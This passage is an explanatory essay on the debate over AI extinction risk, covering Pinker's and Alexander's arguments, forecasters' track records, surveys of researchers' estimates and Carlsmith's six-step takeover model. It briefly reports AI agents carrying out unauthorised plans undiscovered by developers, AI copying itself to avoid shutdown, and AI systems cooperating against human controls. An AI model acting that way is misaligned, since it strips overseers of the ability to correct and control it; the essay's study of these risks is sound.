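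He also argues that intelligence behaves more like a single quantity than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these scores *g*. Alexander cites studies that found similar factors in rats, primates and birds. For AI he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. In the simplest version of such an analysis, a model's score on a test is

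**score = a + b × g + e**

Here *g* is the model's position on the common factor, *a* and *b* depend on the test, and *e* is whatever the common factor doesn't explain. If *e* is small, *g* alone predicts fairly well how a model will do on a new test that resembles the old ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI's skills are unrelated, but it doesn't show that a single ability lies behind them. Scores can rise together because newer models are usually larger, train on more data, and come from developers who want them to improve at everything. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary both increase as they grow up, though neither causes the other. The factor is also weak evidence about abilities that nobody has tested, such as running a war or designing a new kind of factory.

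Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a more careful version of Pinker's complaint. It argues that "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of something, which nobody has shown. Comparing models to preschoolers and high-school students has the same problem, because children's development may be a sequence of different changes rather than a distance along a line. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extend a line on a chart. It doesn't refute Alexander's main argument, which requires only a ranking in which later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything and eventually beat us.

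The common factor doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. A mind that had learned everything in every library would still have to test an untried drug to find out how it affects the body, and its intelligence wouldn't make cells grow faster. Richard Hanania, who published his email exchange with Pinker on these questions as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, had already written about diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns diminish steeply, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human without being far more powerful.

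Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* raises two further objections about steering. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The review argues that this definition makes every sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent, though an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. The supplement to their book replies that good prediction sometimes requires experiments, which are a form of steering. The review answers that this shows only that a passive system can't make certain predictions.

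The review is right about the logic, but the point matters less now that companies have built systems that steer toward goals. The review claims that language models can't act in the world and that the parts of an AI agent that plan and pursue goals are conventional software people can understand. The events of July 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI's agents made and carried out plans that their developers hadn't written and didn't discover for two months.

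Reason also objects that markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict precisely, so it would face many of the same uncertainties as human planners. This is a good argument against omniscience, but it is less reassuring about a conflict, because one side can win without precise predictions if it copes with surprises better than the other.

Some philosophers would object to calling these systems intelligent at all. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), argues that AI systems are just computers and that having a mind requires being an organism with a point of view. If he is right, that matters a great deal for whether AI can suffer but little for the doom argument, which requires only a system that reliably brings about certain results.

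### Dominance, single goals and ordinary engineering

Pinker also thinks that doom stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. This point and the ones that follow appear in IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his September letter. He had argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that being clever is different from wanting something and that goals come from outside intelligence. That is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers from it that a superintelligence needn't want power, while Yudkowsky infers that it needn't want what is good for us. Both inferences are sound. Yudkowsky also needs instrumental convergence to conclude that AI would be dangerous, so refuting him on this point requires explaining why an AI with an ambitious goal wouldn't find power useful.

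Pinker also objects to the assumption that an AI would pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. This is a strong objection to the paperclip story, because real systems have to balance many aims and companies would reject one that couldn't. But MIRI now expects training to produce a messy mixture of drives, as in the supplement's example of the AI that paints a barn red, and such a mixture can still leave out human survival. Pinker's objection does challenge Yudkowsky and Soares to explain why such a system would pursue any of its drives to the point of destroying us, which the paperclip story assumes.

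Pinker takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He thinks apocalyptic stories do nothing to prevent them, and that careful safety engineering would, if combined with independent oversight, liability and human control. But in the same letter he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission weakens his case. Engineering has made cars and aircraft very safe, but mostly where companies had strong reasons to be careful. If the companies building AI are reckless, good safety methods may exist without anyone using them in time.

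Pinker's November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with the deadly ending of *AI 2027*. He points out that 2027, which the scenario's authors considered the most likely year for AGI, was then about six weeks away. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary in Rand's voice, highlights two more of Pinker's arguments. Pinker calls estimates of the chance of extinction "moods with decimal points", and he regards AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse.

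The dependence is real, and RAND's team also treated it as one of the main obstacles to extinction, but it may not last. In Robbins's summary, Alexander expects people to hand over control of these things themselves, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to automate power stations and chip factories. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it, so their dispute is mainly about what kind of thing a very capable AI would be.

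### The end of the world has been predicted before

Many people see the doom argument as the latest in a series of predictions of catastrophe, and the earlier ones did not come true. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would soon return, and his followers settled on 22 October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

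A long list of false alarms should make us sceptical of a new one before we look at the details. Suppose there have been 100 predictions of extinction and all of them failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a run of identical results, gives the next prediction a chance of

**(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1%**

A 1% chance is low, but it isn't negligible when the outcome is everyone's death. It is also only a starting point, which should change with the evidence. If the evidence for the new prediction is 20 times as likely to exist when the prediction is true as when it is false, the probability rises to about 17%. Past false alarms can help us decide how much evidence to require, but we have to examine the evidence for the new prediction to see whether it meets that standard.

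The list also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it. Survivors will always find that every past prediction of extinction was a false alarm, whether such predictions are right one time in a thousand or one time in three. The record of lesser catastrophes doesn't have this gap, because people live through famines and wars and write about them. It includes plenty of false alarms, but also disasters that people had dismissed.

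This point gives the doom argument only limited help, because we can examine why each prediction failed instead of just counting the failures. In most cases, the world didn't survive by luck. Miller based his date on a reading of scripture. Cosmic rays more energetic than the collider's particles had been striking planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them.

Some warnings look mistaken afterwards only because people acted on them. In the 1980s scientists warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. The famines Ehrlich predicted were avoided partly because new crop varieties greatly increased harvests. A warning about AI that led to good safeguards would also look mistaken afterwards.

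A closer comparison may be the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated how quickly the burning air would lose energy and concluded that the reaction couldn't sustain itself. A similar calculation proved wrong in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. Still, the physicists had equations for the danger, whereas nobody has an equation for what an AI will want. This makes the alarm about AI harder to confirm and also harder to dismiss.

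Other critics judge the warnings by who makes them. Alexander accuses Pinker of promoting claims that believers in doom are worried only because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Pinker denies attacking anyone personally. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls this kind of objection "the weirdo argument". He admits that many people in AI safety are odd but doesn't think this is a reason to discount what they say. He criticises the computer scientist Cal Newport for contrasting them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, so Huang has more reason than almost anyone to want people to stay calm.

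### Who has predicted AI well?

A person's track record is better evidence than their lifestyle, and Alexander emphasizes Pinker's. According to Alexander, Pinker has doubted since 2019, when GPT-2 came out, that language models would get much more intelligent. In 2022, the two took part in an argument about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes. GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out how many trophies were on a table if someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected its successors to solve such problems, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson confirms the general picture in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), where he recalls that Pinker and several other sceptics were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

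In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, but Pinker now concedes the main point. The models did make the mistakes he noticed, but he was wrong to treat them as lasting limits, so we should be cautious about similar arguments based on what today's models get wrong.

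Yudkowsky's record is more mixed. One of his successes concerns protein folding, working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In his early versions of the nanotechnology story, a superintelligence solved this problem. In *AGI Ruin* he recalls critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could do so without a planet-sized computer, and says he has heard this objection less since AlphaFold 2. In 2020 that program, built by Google DeepMind, predicted many structures almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

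He was right that better algorithms could overcome what looked like a limit of computing power. But DeepMind made AlphaFold for that one task, so solving it didn't require anything close to a superintelligence. The company trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over several decades. Pinker could fairly cite those structures as an example of knowledge that thinking alone would not have supplied.

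Yudkowsky was less accurate about how AI would develop. He expected it to come from a small group and to leap past the human range. He also doubted for years that researchers could get very far by training neural networks they didn't understand, which is more or less how companies built today's models. He formed much of his view of alignment before those models existed, so while his earlier arguments may still apply to them, someone needs to show that they do.

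In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, whose estimate was at least twice Christiano's and at least about seven times the superforecasters'. But it is a single event, and all of them had thought it unlikely.

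*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives dates for many of its predictions. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the predictions for 2025 and estimated that the quantities it could measure had progressed at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the events described were on schedule. Agent-4 arrives in the story 29 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 45 months, moving its arrival from September 2027 to around the end of 2028. This estimate assumes the pace has not changed since 2025. METR's findings at Anthropic would suggest an earlier date, and Naam's analysis of OpenAI's agents a later one.

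The project's forecast was therefore too aggressive, but much closer than those of people who had expected little to change. That is a respectable result, but it does not by itself show that the forecast is probably right about the ending too.

Predicting what AI will be able to do takes different knowledge from predicting whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Suppose accurate forecasts of AI's abilities persuade someone to raise their estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2035 from 30% to 60%. If they think a superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, their estimate of the risk of extinction from this source rises from 3% to 6%. That is a good reason to take the danger more seriously, but they can't use a forecast about mathematics contests to work out whether the 10% should be 1% or 95%. That depends on the AI's goals, how well people can correct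 them, and what the AI could do to us.

Predictions about those things have a much shorter record. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems would cooperate against human controls has held up better than many people thought it would, but Mechanize has a point that he didn't foresee how easily developers could make capable chatbots behave well in ordinary use. Sceptics who relied on AI remaining incapable have lost an important argument, but this does much less to weaken doubts that a capable AI would kill everyone.

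Forecasters who have done well on other questions may not do well on this one. Superforecasters earned their reputation on politics and economics, and their 2022 forecasts about the mathematics medal were less accurate than the experts'. Similarly, skill at predicting AI's capabilities might not carry over to predicting its goals.

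## How likely researchers and forecasters think it is

Estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Some of the spread is because people answer different questions, but much of it remains when they answer the same one.

Most group estimates come from two organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their figures. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up with people who disagreed strongly about AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who have published in leading AI venues.

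| Who answered | When | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 "concerned" participants in the follow-up | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 11 "sceptical" participants in the follow-up | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
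| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | 10% |

The researchers' question had no deadline and also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so their 10% doesn't show that they are more worried than the tournament's experts. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 2%.

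### The AI Impacts surveys

The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents from two venues. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), had 2,778 from six venues. Not everyone saw the same questions, and 1,321 respondents answered the general one about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the mean was 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Researchers disagree too much for the median alone to summarize their views well.

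AI Impacts asked the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

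Wording affects the answers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes a passage reporting that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave a chance above 10%, depending on the version of the question. Wording affects date estimates even more. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Portfolio notes that the reason for this 56-year gap is unclear.

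Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. AI Impacts defends its methods in an *FAQ* and blames some of the criticism on misunderstandings. The objection has some force, since someone who has never considered the question may write 5% just to avoid ruling extinction out. It is a less convincing explanation for the quarter of respondents who gave 25% or more.

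The general question also doesn't specify how the disaster would happen, so the answers don't show how many researchers accept Yudkowsky's argument. In the 2024 survey, 46% considered a powerful AI with the wrong goals a cause for substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. But 83% were that concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and around 70% about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. A researcher who named another concern could still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

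Both AI Impacts surveys in the table came before the attack on Hugging Face. Cybernews, a technology news site, ran a newer but much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, and more chose economic and political effects than chose misalignment.

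A high probability of "catastrophe" can also cover events far milder than any scenario in this debate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. But a loss of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded.

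### Eight weeks of argument

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after the tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know why. One possible reason was that they hadn't listened to each other properly. For its follow-up, an "adversarial collaboration", the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

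The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell by a fifth, from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not what changed their minds. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining disagreement.

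The institute also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who doubted theoretical arguments said they would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress produced no such ability. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

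The two sides were mostly waiting for different evidence. Concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power in harmful ways. Neither side expected AI's economic effects, or most measures of its progress, to change their minds much. This helps explain why sceptics can see AI improve faster than they predicted and still not expect doom.

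The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. But the groups disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. These figures cover more outcomes as well as more time, so we can't attribute the whole change to the longer period. They do show that many people who call doom by 2100 absurdly unlikely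 still think AI could turn out badly.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points: the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a bad way to predict the future.

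In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader suggests that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with the past, whereas the sceptics could point to history. Another reader agrees that this is probably why, but still sides with the sceptics. If a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people who forecast well and have little to lose by accepting it, the second reader takes that as a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. This reply would be more convincing if superforecasters had shown the same skill on questions about AI and the distant future.

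Even the sceptics' estimate, a 0.12% chance that 8 billion people are killed, amounts to an average of 9.6 million deaths. Many of the sceptics considered their own figures worryingly high.

### Where the reasoning divides

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement by using several language models to extract arguments about AI from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of interviews with scientists and technology executives. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

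On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then paired optimists with pessimists and searched for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. Claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots and 28.6% of the premises. Forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots and 10.7% of the premises. Facts about the present made up 19.0% of the roots and 38.6% of the premises, and values were also less common among the roots than among the premises.

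Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are overstated, while Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and spread quickly through the industry, so that no one gains a lasting advantage. He thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages, much as a spam filter does, and says new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single error for a century or more while modifying itself. He adds that countermeasures are no use after a failure that kills everyone. Most of their other disagreements follow from their disagreement about whether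 progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up.

Koçak and colleagues hope that better evidence can narrow disagreements of this kind, which it couldn't do if the two sides wanted different things. The adversarial collaboration suggests that this may take a long time, since the evidence that people expected to see by 2030 would hardly have narrowed the gap. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample, because hosts tend to invite people with strong opinions. The reasons guests give in an interview may also not be the ones that convinced them.

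### One person, several numbers

Individual estimates attract more attention than surveys, but the event and the period vary from person to person.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given |
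| Scott Alexander, 2023 | About 33% | AI destroys humanity | None given |
| William MacAskill, in Alexander's 2023 list | 3% | Not specified in the list | None given |

Hinton gave his answer to the BBC in September. International Business Times quotes him as adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it", so he was accepting a figure as reasonable, not reporting a calculation. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's, and considers the risk from current models low. Amodei's figure includes disasters in which people misuse AI, while Hinton's and Hubinger's would include those only if everyone died.

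A ten-year estimate can't be compared directly with one for the century without knowing how the risk changes over time. Hinton's 10% is compatible with very different figures for 2100. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance within ten years would grow to about 54% by 2100. If nearly all the danger came in the next decade, because people would either solve alignment by then or die, the figure for 2100 would be only slightly above 10%.

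In April 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that killed most people. He also estimated a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A journalist could accurately quote either 11% or 46% as his "P(doom)". In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), which gives no percentage.

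### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith was more explicit than most people about where his number came from. Carlsmith's 2021 report divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. He estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People will be able to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands how to gain power, at a reasonable cost (65%).
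2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will go on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
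6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05**

or about 5%. The estimates for the difficulty of alignment and for the loss of human power have the most room to rise. If we raise both from 40% to 95% and leave the rest alone, the result is 29%. If we lower both to 10%, it is about 0.3%. Two people who agreed on four of the six steps could therefore differ by a factor of 90.

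Changing two steps isn't enough to reach near certainty, however. Even if alignment were certain to be much harder and power-seeking were certain to disempower humanity, the total would be only 32%, because the other four steps would still be uncertain. If someone also assumes that people can and will build such AI, as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does, and puts the two disputed steps at 95%, the total is about 56%. Raising the fourth step to 95% as well brings it to 81%. To reach a total of 90%, the six steps would have to average more than 98%.

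In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he was still multiplying the same six steps, faster AI progress can't explain all of that increase, because his original figures for the last four give a total just below 10% even when the first two are certain. In that case, he must also have become more worried about alignment, about how far power-seeking would go, or about how bad the result would be.

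### Do many steps make the answer too low?

Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, which is a danger here too because people avoid giving very high probabilities, which sound overconfident. If each of the six steps deserves 95%, the product is 74%. Someone who gives each step 80% to be modest gets 26%.

The list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. The Alignment Newsletter calls Carlsmith's 5% a lower bound because his six claims add a fair number of assumptions, and some disasters wouldn't satisfy all of them. For instance, systems might seize power without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. A commenter on the draft of Carlsmith's report points out that a 5% risk implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter considers an awful lot.

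The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration instead summarised their view by saying that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. If survival depended on six things and each had an 80% chance, humanity's chance of surviving would be 26%. The same 80% figure can therefore support optimism or pessimism, depending on whether we break extinction or survival into steps.

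The method is still useful. A long, vivid story can also make people overestimate the probability of a chain of events, because each detail makes the whole seem more believable, and writing down the steps is a good way to prevent that. Carlsmith anticipated such problems and addressed them in an appendix. A sensible check is to divide both catastrophe and survival into steps and see whether the two probabilities add up to 100%; if not, at least one estimate needs to change.

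### Whose opinion, and how much it can tell us

Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction or anything close to one, so we can't test whether the people who give it a 10% chance are right one time in ten, but we can ask how they came to be in the sample.

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't respond. If all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, the share of researchers giving 10% or more would be about 5% instead of 51%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it would be about 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone doesn't rule them out. Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias in the 2023 survey by comparing how different groups responded. This check is useful, but it can't show what the people who never answered think. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies,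 which publish less than they used to.

People who work on AI safety are a different kind of sample, because many of them chose the job after deciding that the danger was great. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covers 44 people, found that respondents from MIRI gave much higher estimates than everyone else, as a commenter had predicted. MIRI's staff may know the arguments better than most people, but someone who found those arguments weak would be unlikely to apply. Selection can work the other way at a company that builds AI, since people who think their work will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their title on questions that were resolved within a year or so.

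Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but they can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction. For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament therefore also rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought, but the forecasters could all agree and still be wrong.

Estimates can agree without resting on independent evidence. In an extreme example, Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. In 88% of answers, they named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have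 written. The 241 answers may therefore contain little more information than the human estimates in their training data. The same problem, in a milder form, affects estimates from people in a small community who read the same essays.

Averaging the adversarial collaboration's two forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Both methods are reasonable, and choosing between them changes the answer more than most new evidence would.

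These studies show that concern about extinction isn't confined to Yudkowsky's circle, and that very few large groups of experts share his confidence. They are much weaker evidence about whether the true risk is closer to 1% or 20%. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, when we will learn which side understood the near future better. The institute leaves open how much a good record on those questions should make us trust the same people's forecasts about 2100.
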